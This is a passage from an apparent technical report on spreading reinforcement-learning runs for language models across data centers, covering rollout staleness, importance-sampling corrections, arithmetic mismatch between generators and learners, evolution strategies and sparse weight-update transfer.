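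Some experiments test the effect of training on older rollouts, though they look like tests of reuse. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) generated the rollouts for 4,096 updates in four large stages. The last updates in each stage used rollouts about a thousand updates old, but the learner used each rollout only once, so E stayed at 1. The method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models. It made generation 1.82 times as fast, partly because the training software no longer took up GPU memory during generation, and that speedup alone would lower g to 0.73.

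Learning from such old rollouts required ignoring the low-scoring ones that the policy had become very unlikely to produce. Without this safeguard, a run with loose limits on ρ improved quickly and then collapsed. With more conventional methods, rollouts become harmful much sooner. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for GRPO and two related algorithms as the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16.

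*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) tested whether a developer could save the rollouts from one run and train the same base model on them again without generating new ones. Repeating the original RL algorithm on the saved rollouts generally led to collapse. Training the model to imitate them, including the wrong answers, in the order the first run had produced them recovered that run's performance. Often the rollouts from the last few steps were enough. So learning can take little compute once good rollouts exist, and much of the compute in RL goes into reaching a policy that can produce them. A developer can use saved rollouts to reproduce an existing model, but still has to generate new ones to train a better model.

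### What keeps generation expensive

Longer rollouts slow the generator down because their KV caches take up more memory, so fewer fit on a GPU at a time. If this halved u_g, g would rise to 0.91.

RL itself tends to lengthen rollouts. Cognition's model learned to think longer and take more turns on hard problems. But Cognition also saw it reason in loops and check its work too often. The company plans to train it out of these habits, which may reverse some of the growth in length.

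Very hard tasks raise k much further than the earlier examples do. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight contain a success, which puts k at about 13 and g at 0.96. Larger groups make RL even more generation-heavy only if the learner skips part of each group. A group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing a success. If the learner trains on all 64 rollouts, k is only 2.1 and g is 0.81, lower than with groups of eight. If it trains on just eight of the 64, including any successes, k is about 17 and g is 0.97.

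Training on a selection makes sense because most of the failures in such a group carry much the same information. Dynamic sampling is the simplest way to select. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes a run that used it, with 48 GPUs assigned to generation and 16 to learning, an allotted generation share of 0.75. A stricter filter would raise the generation share. In the baseline, training on only a quarter of the rollouts now used would raise k to 10 and g to 0.95.

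Selecting rollouts could also cancel out the savings from faster generation. If generation becomes three times as fast and a developer responds by generating three times as many rollouts for each one it trains on, k rises to 7.5 and g returns to 0.83. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better the selected rollouts are. Selecting tasks instead of rollouts lowers k. For example, the training recipe tested in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) stops returning to problems the model has already mastered.

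### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies would remove the learner's usual work altogether. They improve a model by making small random changes to its weights and seeing which changes raise the reward. One step goes as follows:

1. For each of N trial models, draw a random number for every weight. Call the whole set of numbers ε_n.
2. Add σε_n to the current weights θ, where σ sets the size of the change, run the altered model on some tasks, and record its reward.
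3. Rescale the N rewards so that their average is zero. Call the results r̂_n.
4. Update the weights: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂_n ε_n, where α sets the size of the step.

With two trial models and rescaled rewards of 1 and −1, the weights move toward the first random change and away from the second. The average of these moves over enough trials approximates the gradient. No step requires a backward pass, so nearly all the computing is generation and g is close to 1.

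The method also needs almost no communication between sites. A computer's random numbers follow from a short starting number called a seed, so any site can recreate another site's ε_n from its seed. In *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), workers exchange a 32-bit seed and a 32-bit reward for each trial, so a thousand trials would take 8 kilobytes. Every site then computes the same update, so none has to send out new weights.

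Evolution strategies were slow on large models because a GPU can't share one fetch of the weights among many trials when each trial has its own full set. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* by building each random change to the weights from two thin matrices, which lets all the trials share the main computation. Their method, EGGROLL, reached up to 91% of the speed of pure inference and was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks.

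The largest model trained this way has 72 billion weights, but Korotyshova and colleagues adjusted only a few thousand numbers that control a small add-on to it. They first trained the add-on in the ordinary way, on examples. On a 32-billion-weight model with 128 GPUs, their method reached a set accuracy in math up to 7.8 times as fast as GRPO applied to the same kind of add-on. Adjusting so few numbers limits what a model can learn. In tests on smaller models, the method matched full GRPO on grade-school math, at about 87%, but scored 56% on following instructions, where full GRPO scored 69%.

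The largest model reported to have had all its weights trained with evolution strategies has 32 billion parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) first showed that the method could train all the weights of models with billions of parameters, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) extended it to models with 1.5 to 32 billion. On math problems, the models in the second paper were more likely than RL-trained ones to find a correct answer when allowed several attempts, but had no such advantage with a single attempt. In the grade-school tests, the two methods typically became equal at two attempts.

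*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger models needed fewer trials, even though they have more weights to adjust. However, *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that standard evolution strategies often use a great many GPU-hours. The results so far also come mostly from short tasks. An agent's task may take hours, and evolution strategies would get only one score from it, for one random change to the weights. Kimi K2.5, the model behind Composer 2, has about 30 times as many weights as the largest model trained in full with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies may eventually be used for dispersed training, but developers can't yet count on them to replace GRPO.

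### Whether a larger share means a larger cluster

A lower g gives the learner a larger share of the run, but the learner's cluster grows only if the run doesn't shrink. Suppose a run uses 12,000 identical GPUs, 2,000 of them for learning. If g then falls, the developer might keep all 12,000 and do more RL, or keep the learner at 2,000 and use fewer GPUs overall.

| Illustrative change | g | Learner's GPUs if the total stays at 12,000 | Total GPUs if the learner stays at 2,000 |
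| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 0.83 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Generation three times as fast | 0.63 | 4,500 | about 5,300 |
| Generation three times as fast, four passes | 0.29 | about 8,500 | about 2,800 |
| Generation three times as fast, k tripled | 0.83 | 2,000 | 12,000 |

If the total stays fixed, faster generation more than doubles the size of the learner, and the run completes 2.25 times as many updates per day. If the learner stays fixed, the whole run may fit in a data center that was previously too small, in which case spreading it across sites would be unnecessary, though no harder than before. The row with four passes is harder to interpret because an update on reused rollouts probably improves the model less than one on new rollouts.

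Cognition's training steps became six times as fast in three months, after adjusting for batch size, while the company expanded its training compute. SWE-1.6 had access to about a hundred times as much compute as its predecessor and trained on thousands of GPUs. The speedup may not have caused the expansion, and one company's choice is weak evidence of what others will do. But NVIDIA (2026) similarly promotes its software for faster rollouts as a way to complete more training within a fixed compute budget.

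The learner's absolute size matters too. Even the 8,500 GPUs in the table are fewer than the roughly 10,500 that Reflection used for Beam's whole RL run, and a developer with a site that large could keep the learner there. The learner's size limits only the biggest runs, so a low g matters most to developers whose plans already exceed their largest site. If the largest site available holds 100,000 GPUs and the learner fills it, the whole run can have 600,000 GPUs at a g of 0.83, about 267,000 at 0.63 and about 142,000 at 0.29.

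Whether developers keep buying more RL depends on what it gives them. Khatri and colleagues, who spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness. With B set to 1 for illustration, a run that uses C_mid achieves half the possible gain, three times as much compute achieves three quarters, and nine times as much achieves 90%. A developer far along this curve would do better to use the savings to make its runs smaller, so that they fit at one site. But the curve describes one model and a fixed set of tasks, and developers can add new tasks. Cognition greatly increased the number of training environments for SWE-1.6 and reported that the model kept improving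 with longer training.

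## Long tasks and the need for fresh rollouts

Spreading a run across sites is worthwhile when generation is a large share of the work, but it will work only if the learner can use rollouts from earlier versions of the policy. Sending weights to a distant site and working on a long task both make rollouts older, but a task of a few hours adds far more delay than sending weights over a reasonably fast link.

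### Correcting for an older policy

RL aims to raise the average reward of the current policy, π. In asynchronous RL, an older policy, μ, generates the rollouts. They contain too many of the choices that μ was more likely to make and too few of those that π is more likely to make, so an update that ignores the difference can move the weights in the wrong direction.

Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each token a weight. If token a follows the history h, meaning all the text before it, the weight is the ratio

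ρ = π(a | h) / μ(a | h)

Suppose μ gave a token a probability of 0.10 and π gives it 0.15. The token appears in old rollouts only two thirds as often as it would in new ones, so the learner weights each occurrence by 1.5.

GRPO uses the same ratio but limits its effect by maximizing the smaller of ρ·A and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage A, the token in the example is already past the limit and has no effect on the update. With a negative advantage it counts in full, because the update would bring its probability back toward the old value. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) points out that clipping checks only the token the generator picked, so the probabilities of all the other tokens can drift. Clipping also wastes more data as rollouts age, because more of their tokens start out beyond the limits.

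One way to waste less is to stop using μ for two purposes. A blog post by mohakchugh explains how AReaL, an asynchronous RL system from 2025, does this. It picks a recent policy, π_prox, and maximizes

(π_prox / μ) · min( u·A, clip(u, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ), where u = π / π_prox

The first factor corrects for the age of the rollout. The clipping then limits how far the policy moves from a recent version, rather than from an old and probably worse one. With this change, training on rollouts up to eight updates old lowered accuracy by about one point.

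None of these formulas corrects the histories. Suppose a coding agent used to open the wrong file first and has since learned not to. The old rollouts still train it on what to do after opening the wrong file, a situation it now rarely meets. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, put an upper limit on the error that remains after token-level weighting:

error ≤ 2 · A_max · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T)²

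T is the number of tokens in the rollout, d_t is the largest possible gap between the two policies at token t, and A_max is the largest possible advantage. If the gap is the same at every token, the limit grows with the square of the rollout's length. It is about 150 times as high for a rollout of 100,000 tokens as for one of 8,192, a common maximum in experiments. The actual error may be far below the limit, but the formula is a good reason not to assume results from short tasks carry over to long ones.

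Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in a rollout would correct the histories too, but the products vary wildly. A thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, and a thousand of 0.99 to about 0.00004. A few rollouts then determine almost the whole update. The effective sample size, which is (Σw)² / Σw² for weights w, measures this problem. If 99 rollouts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the 100 rollouts are worth about 8.5 equally weighted ones. *Stable Asynchrony*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, found that stale rollouts cause a milder form of the same problem in GRPO and similar methods, with a small fraction of the samples dominating the updates.

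### Older weights and different arithmetic

The ratio ρ can differ from 1 even when the generator has the newest weights, because of the mismatch between generation and training software that Jaghouar and colleagues encountered. In 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues showed that this mismatch makes RL off-policy even when it is meant to be on-policy.

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Generators and learners process text in differently shaped batches, so they add numbers in different orders. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 2 is 2.015625. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 gives a result halfway between those numbers, which rounds back to 2, and adding it a second time changes nothing. But adding 0.0078125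 to itself first and then adding 2 gives 2.015625.

The effect can be larger in models that use only some of their weights for each token, because a small difference may change which weights the model uses. *Your RL Training Loop Is a Distributed Systems Problem*, by machinelearningatscale, reports that this destabilized training of DeepSeek's V3.2 model.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error exactly. The learner computes each token's probability once more, using the weights the generator had. Call this π_old. Then

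log π − log μ = (log π − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ)

The first difference comes from newer weights and the second from arithmetic. Suppose the generator recorded a probability of 0.20, and the learner computes 0.21 with the same weights and 0.30 with the current ones. The ratio is 1.5, the product of 1.43 from the newer weights and 1.05 from the arithmetic.

Small differences in arithmetic between generation and training can be enough to ruin a run. *IsoExec* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes a Fireworks AI experiment with the model GLM-5.2. Clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. When generation and training computed exactly the same probabilities, clipping discarded no tokens and training stayed stable.

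Engineers can get this exact agreement by making both programs round and add in the same order, as Zhang and colleagues did on 64 of Google's TPU chips. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ryabinin (2026) considers full agreement impractical because it would slow generation too much. Ryabinin instead estimates the steady bias that the mismatch adds to each update and subtracts it, which worked on models with 0.6 to 30 billion weights. But in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that exact agreement lowered generation throughput by only 8.7% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Many developers would accept that slowdown. It would be much larger if agreement required them to give up 4-bit generation, which Cognition found two to three times as fast.

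Arithmetic mismatch occurs as easily between two machines in the same room as between machines on different continents. Distance matters only indirectly, because a developer who rents GPUs wherever they are available may end up with several kinds of chip, and each kind needs software whose arithmetic matches the learner's. Shen and colleagues have extended their matching software to AMD's MI355X.

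### Task length and distance

If a generator keeps the same weights throughout a rollout, the rollout's staleness when the learner uses it is roughly

(link delay + time to finish the task + time spent waiting for the learner) / time between updates

The link delay here is the time new weights take to reach the generator. The table is based on an assumed delay of one minute and no waiting, and all its figures are illustrative.

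| Task length | Time between updates | Versions that pass during the task | Versions added by the link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 24 | 0.2 |
| 2 hours | 20 seconds | 360 | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 minutes | 20 seconds | 6 | 3 |

If the learner updates every five minutes, a two-hour task ends 24 model versions behind, even when the generator is next to the learner. Moving the generator to another continent raises that to 24.2. With updates every 20 seconds, the link adds three versions, which could matter for short tasks, but the two-hour task would already be 360 versions behind without it. So for long tasks the difficulty is asynchrony itself, which a developer with a single huge data center also faces.

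A one-minute delay is realistic if the learner sends only compressed changes, as it did for Composer 2. Sending a full copy of a model the size of Kimi K2.5 takes minutes to hours, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Jiang. If the learner updates the model every five minutes, a one-hour transfer would add 12 versions of lag, half as many as the two-hour task adds.

Rollouts also become staler while they wait to be used. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) observes that when generators produce rollouts faster than the learner can use them, finished rollouts pile up. Each update makes every waiting rollout one version older, and the extra rollouts don't speed up the learner, which is already busy. The developer can prevent this by using fewer generators or discarding the surplus.

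GRPO causes a different kind of waiting because it can't compute advantages until every attempt in a group has finished. If eight attempts at a task take between 30 minutes and two hours, the fastest waits 90 minutes for the slowest. With the model updated every five minutes, that attempt falls another 18 versions behind. Hu and colleagues avoid this wait by making one attempt at each task and comparing its reward with the batch average. With everything else held the same, their results were within half a point of those from group-based training.

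### If learning had to be on-policy

If long tasks turned out to need completely fresh rollouts, generation and learning would have to alternate. Separate pools of GPUs would each sit idle while the other was busy, so the most efficient arrangement would be a single cluster in which every GPU generates and then every GPU learns. This is the best argument for bringing RL back to one site, because it holds even if generation takes most of the compute.

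The idle time is easy to calculate. Let a step need W GPU-hours, of which the fraction g is generation. M GPUs that switch between the two jobs finish in W/M hours. A generating pool of G GPUs and a learning pool of L GPUs need

gW/G + (1−g)W/L

If the developer divides M GPUs in proportion to the work, each phase takes W/M, so the step takes twice as long and the average GPU is idle half the time. The best division makes the ratio of G to L equal to √g : √(1−g), and the step then takes

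(W/M) · (1 + 2√(g(1−g)))

At the baseline g of 0.83, the step takes 1.75 times as long as with time-sharing, and the GPUs are idle 43% of the time. The link makes this worse because generators can't start until the new weights arrive. A one-minute delay would make a five-minute step a fifth longer and a 20-second step four times as long.

These losses might still be acceptable to a developer who has no large cluster. The learner's GPUs can also generate, so only the distant ones have to stop during learning. With 12,000 GPUs, 2,000 of them at the learner's site, a step takes 1.83 times as long as it would with all 12,000 in one place, ignoring communication time between sites. That is still 3.3 times as fast as using the 2,000 alone. A developer with two models to train could also alternate them, with one generating while the other learns. Both pools of GPUs stay busy if their sizes are in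 proportion to the generation and learning work. On-policy learning would therefore favor whoever owns the biggest single site, but distant GPUs would still be useful.

It would also make training on long tasks very slow at any site. No update could happen until its rollouts had finished, so a thousand updates on two-hour tasks would take at least 83 days, compared with three and a half days at five minutes per update. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates needed, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

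Alternating between generation and training was much slower than running them at the same time, even in measurements on short tasks. On six GPUs, Li, Ling and colleagues timed a synchronous step at 97.0 seconds and an asynchronous one at 26.2 seconds. According to the *Recipe* documentation for verl, an open-source RL library, separate, fully asynchronous pools trained Qwen2.5-7B 2.35 to 2.67 times as fast on 128 GPUs, with no significant effect on the results. Both gains came from asynchrony, not from distance between sites, so a developer with only one site has the same reason to learn from old rollouts. Yet most large-scale RL for language models is still synchronous, according to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

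### Changing weights during a rollout

When new weights arrive during a rollout, the generator can discard the rollout, finish it with the old weights, or continue it with the new ones. The last option limits staleness without wasting work. PipelineRL, a 2025 system, made it well known, and Composer 2's generators used it.

The generator pauses its rollouts, loads the new weights and resumes where it stopped. vLLM's *async rl* documentation describes controls for pausing and resuming and for labeling each set of weights with a version number. The generator also has to store each token's probability under the weights that produced it, so the learner can compute ρ for each token.

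In the two-hour example, the first tokens are 24 versions old when the rollout ends, but the last are almost new. If the model writes at a steady pace, the average token is 12 versions old instead of 24. A one-minute link delay still adds 0.2 of a version to every token's age.

If the weights change during a rollout, no single policy produces the whole rollout, and the later steps build on decisions made with the oldest weights. The KV cache also holds values computed with the old weights. The generator can keep using them, which adds a small error, or process the whole conversation again, as Reflection's generators did for Beam. With updates every 20 seconds, a two-hour rollout would go through 360 sets of weights, and reprocessing a long conversation each time would take a lot of compute. The generator could instead skip most versions and accept rollouts that are a little older.

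Developers who use this method often still keep staleness low. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) describes a run that changed weights during rollouts but let the rollouts fall at most two updates behind. The *Async Training & Partial Rollout* guide for OpenRLHF, another open-source library, recommends starting with a lag of about one update and raising it only if generation is holding up the learner. A two-hour task can't stay within these lags unless updates are at least an hour apart.

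### How much staleness training has tolerated

Other experiments have used lags much longer than two updates. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues presented REINFORCE Zero, which makes the generator's and learner's arithmetic agree exactly and then applies importance weights without clipping them or discarding any rollouts. It trained stably for 20,000 updates and learned at a lag of 64 updates on tool-use tasks. On math problems it ran at lags of 2 and 8. Its training steps were 2.40 times as fast as those of synchronous training with the same matched arithmetic. At five minutes per update, a lag of 64 would be enough for a task lasting more than five hours.

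Shen and colleagues explain the result by the way the two errors behave. The effect of older weights changes smoothly, so importance sampling can correct it, while arithmetic errors fluctuate and persist. By contrast, Li, Zhou and Lan found that the arithmetic error stayed about the same size during training, while the error from old weights compounded because a biased update moved the learner further from the generator, which made the next update more biased. The two accounts may be compatible, since an error can vary from token to token while its average size stays constant. If exact arithmetic makes large lags safe, rounding may have partly caused many earlier failures that researchers attributed to staleness.

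Yang and colleagues observed one such failure when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, on math problems with responses of up to 32,000 tokens. They compared lags of one and eight updates and kept the other settings the same. At a lag of eight, GRPO collapsed after 429 steps, and GSPO, a variant that computes one ratio for the whole response, collapsed after 424.

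Their remedy tightens the clipping for the tenth of the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. If q is the size of log ρ at which that tenth begins, the limit on the side where the token has drifted becomes

ε / (1 + (|log ρ| / q)²)

A token at twice q gets a limit of 0.04 instead of 0.2. They combined this with GSPO and a method that makes the learner use the same parts of the model for each token as the generator did. The resulting model scored 35.8% at a lag of one and 34.8% at a lag of eight on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The test had only 30 problems, with eight attempts at each, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. The collapse is much clearer evidence, but it isn't inevitable at that lag. DPPO, an earlier method that limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio, avoided it too.

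Li, Ling and colleagues found that ordinary asynchronous training lowered accuracy but did not collapse. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens and a staleness setting of eight. Synchronous training averaged 41.1% over six tests, and ordinary asynchronous training averaged 36.3%. The gap was much larger (45.1% against 29.2%) when a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, used a code interpreter over several turns.

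They responded by discarding surplus rollouts before they could get old, which raised the two asynchronous scores to 41.3% and 47.9%. They chose which to discard by counting all the updates that passed while a rollout waited, but gave less weight to updates during generation if the newer policy would have written nearly the same text. Discarding purely by age gave lower scores, 39.2% and 45.8%, and it risks removing the hardest problems, since those take longest. That risk would be greater in a run with tasks of very different lengths. With the weighted rule, a step took 28.2 seconds, only two seconds longer than without it. The method also increases k, which adds to the work that can move to other sites.

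Li, Zhou and Lan ran a harsher test on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The generator kept its original weights for all 40 training steps. On-policy training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%, but training on the stale rollouts without correction reduced it to 0.2%. The best standard correction, importance sampling combined with Ryabinin's method, reached 32.0%. The error from storing weights in 8 bits was easier to correct in this setup. When the generator had current weights stored that way, Ryabinin's method alone matched on-policy accuracy.

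With the larger model, importance sampling stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the number of samples. Li, Zhou and Lan sent the generator new weights whenever the effective sample size fell below that threshold. This prevented the collapses that their other corrections had failed to prevent. The same rule could be used with a distant generator if the weights arrived before the policy had changed much further.

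They also cite a finding that the collapse of asynchronous GRPO depends on staleness multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. So lag measured in updates is only a rough guide to how much the policy has changed, since eight large updates can change it more than 64 small ones. This may be one reason the experiments disagree about how much lag is safe. It also helps explain how Tian, Xie and Wei could use rollouts a thousand updates old.

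The length of an experiment also matters. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, and raised its AIME accuracy from 21.7% to 33.7%. They discarded any rollout whose token probabilities had changed too much on average since the generator produced it. When they didn't, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates and ended at 30.6%, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the benefit. In a test on another small model, discarding individual tokens instead of whole rollouts did worse, and training collapsed by step 1,237. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a Python tool, their method remained stable for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight.

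Other work also suggests that developers can manage staleness. *COPC* (2026) adjusts the correction for old weights and the advantage estimate together. It reports that its gains persist at a staleness of 64 steps and that it trains 1.7 times as fast as a synchronous version. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports a problem with long tasks. REINFORCE, the simple algorithm on which many of these methods build, worked well when a model answered in a single turn but got worse in large asynchronous runs with agents. Capping the importance weights made training stable again.

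Developers already train much larger models on longer tasks than these controlled experiments did. *Ring-Zero* (Zhou, 2026) describes RL on a model with a trillion weights, using clipped importance sampling and a correction for arithmetic mismatch. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes RL on a model with 3 trillion weights, contexts of up to a million tokens and clusters of 10,000 accelerators. These runs are evidence that RL works at that scale, but they don't measure how much staleness reduces accuracy.

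Tasks that take hours remain the largest gap in the evidence. At 50 tokens a second, an agent that spent half of a two-hour task writing would produce 180,000 tokens, more than five times the limit in Yang and colleagues' experiments. With an update every five minutes, its first tokens would be 24 versions old by the end. If those tokens are too stale, the developer can update less often and use more rollouts each time. With half an hour between updates, the first tokens would be four versions old, and a one-minute link delay would add 0.03 of a version. The model would probably learn more slowly, but the distance to the generators would matter even less.

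## What must travel between sites and what each generating site must hold

The one-minute link delay depends on weight updates staying small. They are small because rounding removes most of the changes, so a training method that takes larger steps could make them large again. Larger models and longer tasks also raise the minimum size of each generating site.

### Why most weights don't change

The learner usually keeps a master copy of every weight in 32 bits and rounds it to a shorter format, most often bfloat16, to run the model. The generators use only the rounded copy. Bfloat16 has 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighboring values near a weight w is about |w|/128. A weight in the middle of its rounding interval must move about half that gap, or |w|/256, before its rounded value changes.

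RL updates are usually much smaller. Most developers use Adam, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that moves each weight by

Δw = −η · m / √v

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. Large gradients raise m and √v together, so the fraction is usually at most about 1 and the step at most about η. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate the effect of a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003. A weight of 0.01 has to move about 0.00004 to change its rounded value, which takes about 13 steps in the same direction. A single step is likely to change the rounded value only for weights smaller than 256η, or about 0.0008. In the five models they examined, 95% to 98% of the weights were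 larger than that.

They then trained these models, which had 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on math problems with GRPO for 400 updates. On average, each update left about 99% of the rounded weights unchanged, and even the worst left more than 98% unchanged. The learner was still training nearly every weight, since about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. The small changes add up in the master copy until they are large enough to change the rounded weights.

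The PULSE method sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. In a live run over the public internet with 7-billion-weight models, updates averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy. At the run's bandwidth of roughly 400 megabits per second, an average update would take about two seconds to send and a full copy nearly five minutes.

More than 97% of the rounded weights were unchanged after 32 updates, so a generator that fetched only every 32nd version would download less than 3% of the weights each time. Fetching weights this infrequently suits long tasks, for which a developer may not want to change weights often.

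*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 671 billion weights, where at least 98% of the weights stayed the same after each update. It also tested five kinds of RL on a 30-billion-weight model, including asynchronous RL and RL with agents, and between 99.3% and 99.4% of the weights stayed the same in every case. More than 99% of the 32-bit master weights did change at each update, which confirms that rounding hides the changes. Rounding hides more of them in coarser formats. In one GRPO run, an update changed 2.4% of the weights in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than bfloat16), 0.61% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in the 8-bit format FP8.

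Other measurements are somewhat higher. verl's *Delta Weight Sync* reports that 1% to 3% of the bytes changed per step in models with up to 72 billion weights. Jiang described an internal run in which about 0.5% of FP8 weights changed at later steps, well above 0.07%. In four-bit formats, groups of weights share a scaling factor and the update has to include any change to it, so a low count of changed weights doesn't guarantee an equally small file.

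The size of an update depends on the fraction of weights that change, p. A bfloat16 weight takes two bytes, and a changed one needs about four more to record its position, so the uncompressed update is about 3p times the size of the model. Hu, Zhao and colleagues estimate that compression can reduce this to about 1.6p. When 0.62% of the weights change, the compressed update is about a hundredth of the size of the model, and at 3% it is about a twentieth. Without compression, sending only the changes saves nothing once a third of the weights change.

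Developers no longer need to build this themselves. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes an open-source version that passes updates through cloud storage. When Hugging Face used it to train a small model with the learner and generator on separate networks, each update stopped generation for only about a second. THUDM's *Delta Weight Sync* documents a similar tool, with an example for a model with 355 billion weights.

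### What could make updates large again

The most direct way to keep more updates from rounding away is to raise the learning rate. At ten times the rate in the example, a single step could change weights up to about 0.008, close to the median weight in several of the models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined. But RL seems unable to use such rates with Adam. In their GRPO experiments, training became unstable above about 0.000005. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With one RL method, models trained at 0.000005 or more lost nearly all their ability to do the tasks. The need for stability therefore keeps RL at learning rates where most updates round away.

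A different optimizer might not have the same limit. Muon, which some developers now use in place of Adam, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, splitting the averaged gradient into separate directions and giving them all about the same strength. Miahi and Belilovsky warn that their results may not carry over to Muon, and Jiang lists this as an open question. No 2026 study appears to have measured how many rounded weights change during RL with Muon.

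Most Muon updates would probably still round away, based on a rough estimate from the results of Ruan, Lin and colleagues. In the version of Muon they used, the typical step per weight is the learning rate divided by √d, where d is the number of inputs to the matrix. At their higher learning rate of 0.00003, the step would be about 0.0000009 with 1,024 inputs. They also measured Muon's steps as 3.53 times as large as Adam's at a learning rate of 0.000001, so Muon's steps were at most about 0.0000035 if Adam's were no larger than the learning rate. Both figures are close to or below the 0.000003 in the PULSE example. However, they are averages over many weights. Unlike Adam, Muon doesn't limit each weight's step separately, so a minority of weights could move much further.

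Developers also have a reason to use larger steps with Muon. On the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, Muon at the higher learning rate raised late-training success from 29% to 55% with one RL method. When Ruan, Lin and colleagues scaled Muon's steps down to the size of Adam's, the advantage disappeared. The larger steps that helped the model learn would also make updates bigger. On a 3-billion-weight model, though, Adam with a better learning rate did nearly as well as Muon.

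Many open models were pretrained with Adam, which is a reason to keep Muon's steps small when training them further. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) found that switching such a model to Muon disrupts what it has learned, and that larger updates do more damage. The experiments didn't include RL. A model pretrained with Muon may not have this problem, so its developer could be freer to take large steps.

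A denser training signal, such as a score for every token, would probably matter less than either change. Adam's step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so more feedback doesn't automatically produce larger steps. A denser signal could make the gradients more consistent, so that they cancel less in m. In the extreme case where every weight moved by the full 0.000003 in the same direction at every update, a weight of 0.01 would cross a rounding boundary about once in 26 updates, so about 4% of such weights would change each time. The updates sent between sites would be several times larger but still much smaller than the model. A denser signal might also make higher learning rates stable, which would have a bigger effect, but that is speculation.

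If updates stopped being sparse, developers could still send full copies. By Jiang's estimate, a model the size of Kimi K2.5 takes up roughly 500 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, which would take just under seven minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. That would add less than a quarter of a version to the staleness if updates came every half hour. If they came every five minutes, the link couldn't send every version, so the generators would have to skip some.

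Sites can also keep generating while new weights are being sent. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for RL with agents, built partly at Alibaba, that sent full copies of a 32-billion-weight model between two clusters over 200-gigabit Ethernet. Each transfer took 157 seconds, but the generators stopped work for only 9.6 of them. Dense updates would therefore inconvenience data centers with good links, but they would rule out home connections for any large model.

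### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps updates small without rounding. The developer freezes the original weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

Every generator stores W once and then needs only new versions of B and A. Nearly all the numbers in the adapter change at each update, so Hu, Zhao and colleagues send the whole adapter. The adapter's size depends on its rank, not on the optimizer or learning rate, so LoRA updates would stay small even if Muon made full-model updates dense. Qu and colleagues also found that LoRA narrowed the gap between Muon and Adam. However, LoRA limits the number of directions in which the developer can change each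 matrix.

LoRA doesn't make the generating site any smaller, because the site still has to hold all of W.

### How small a site can be

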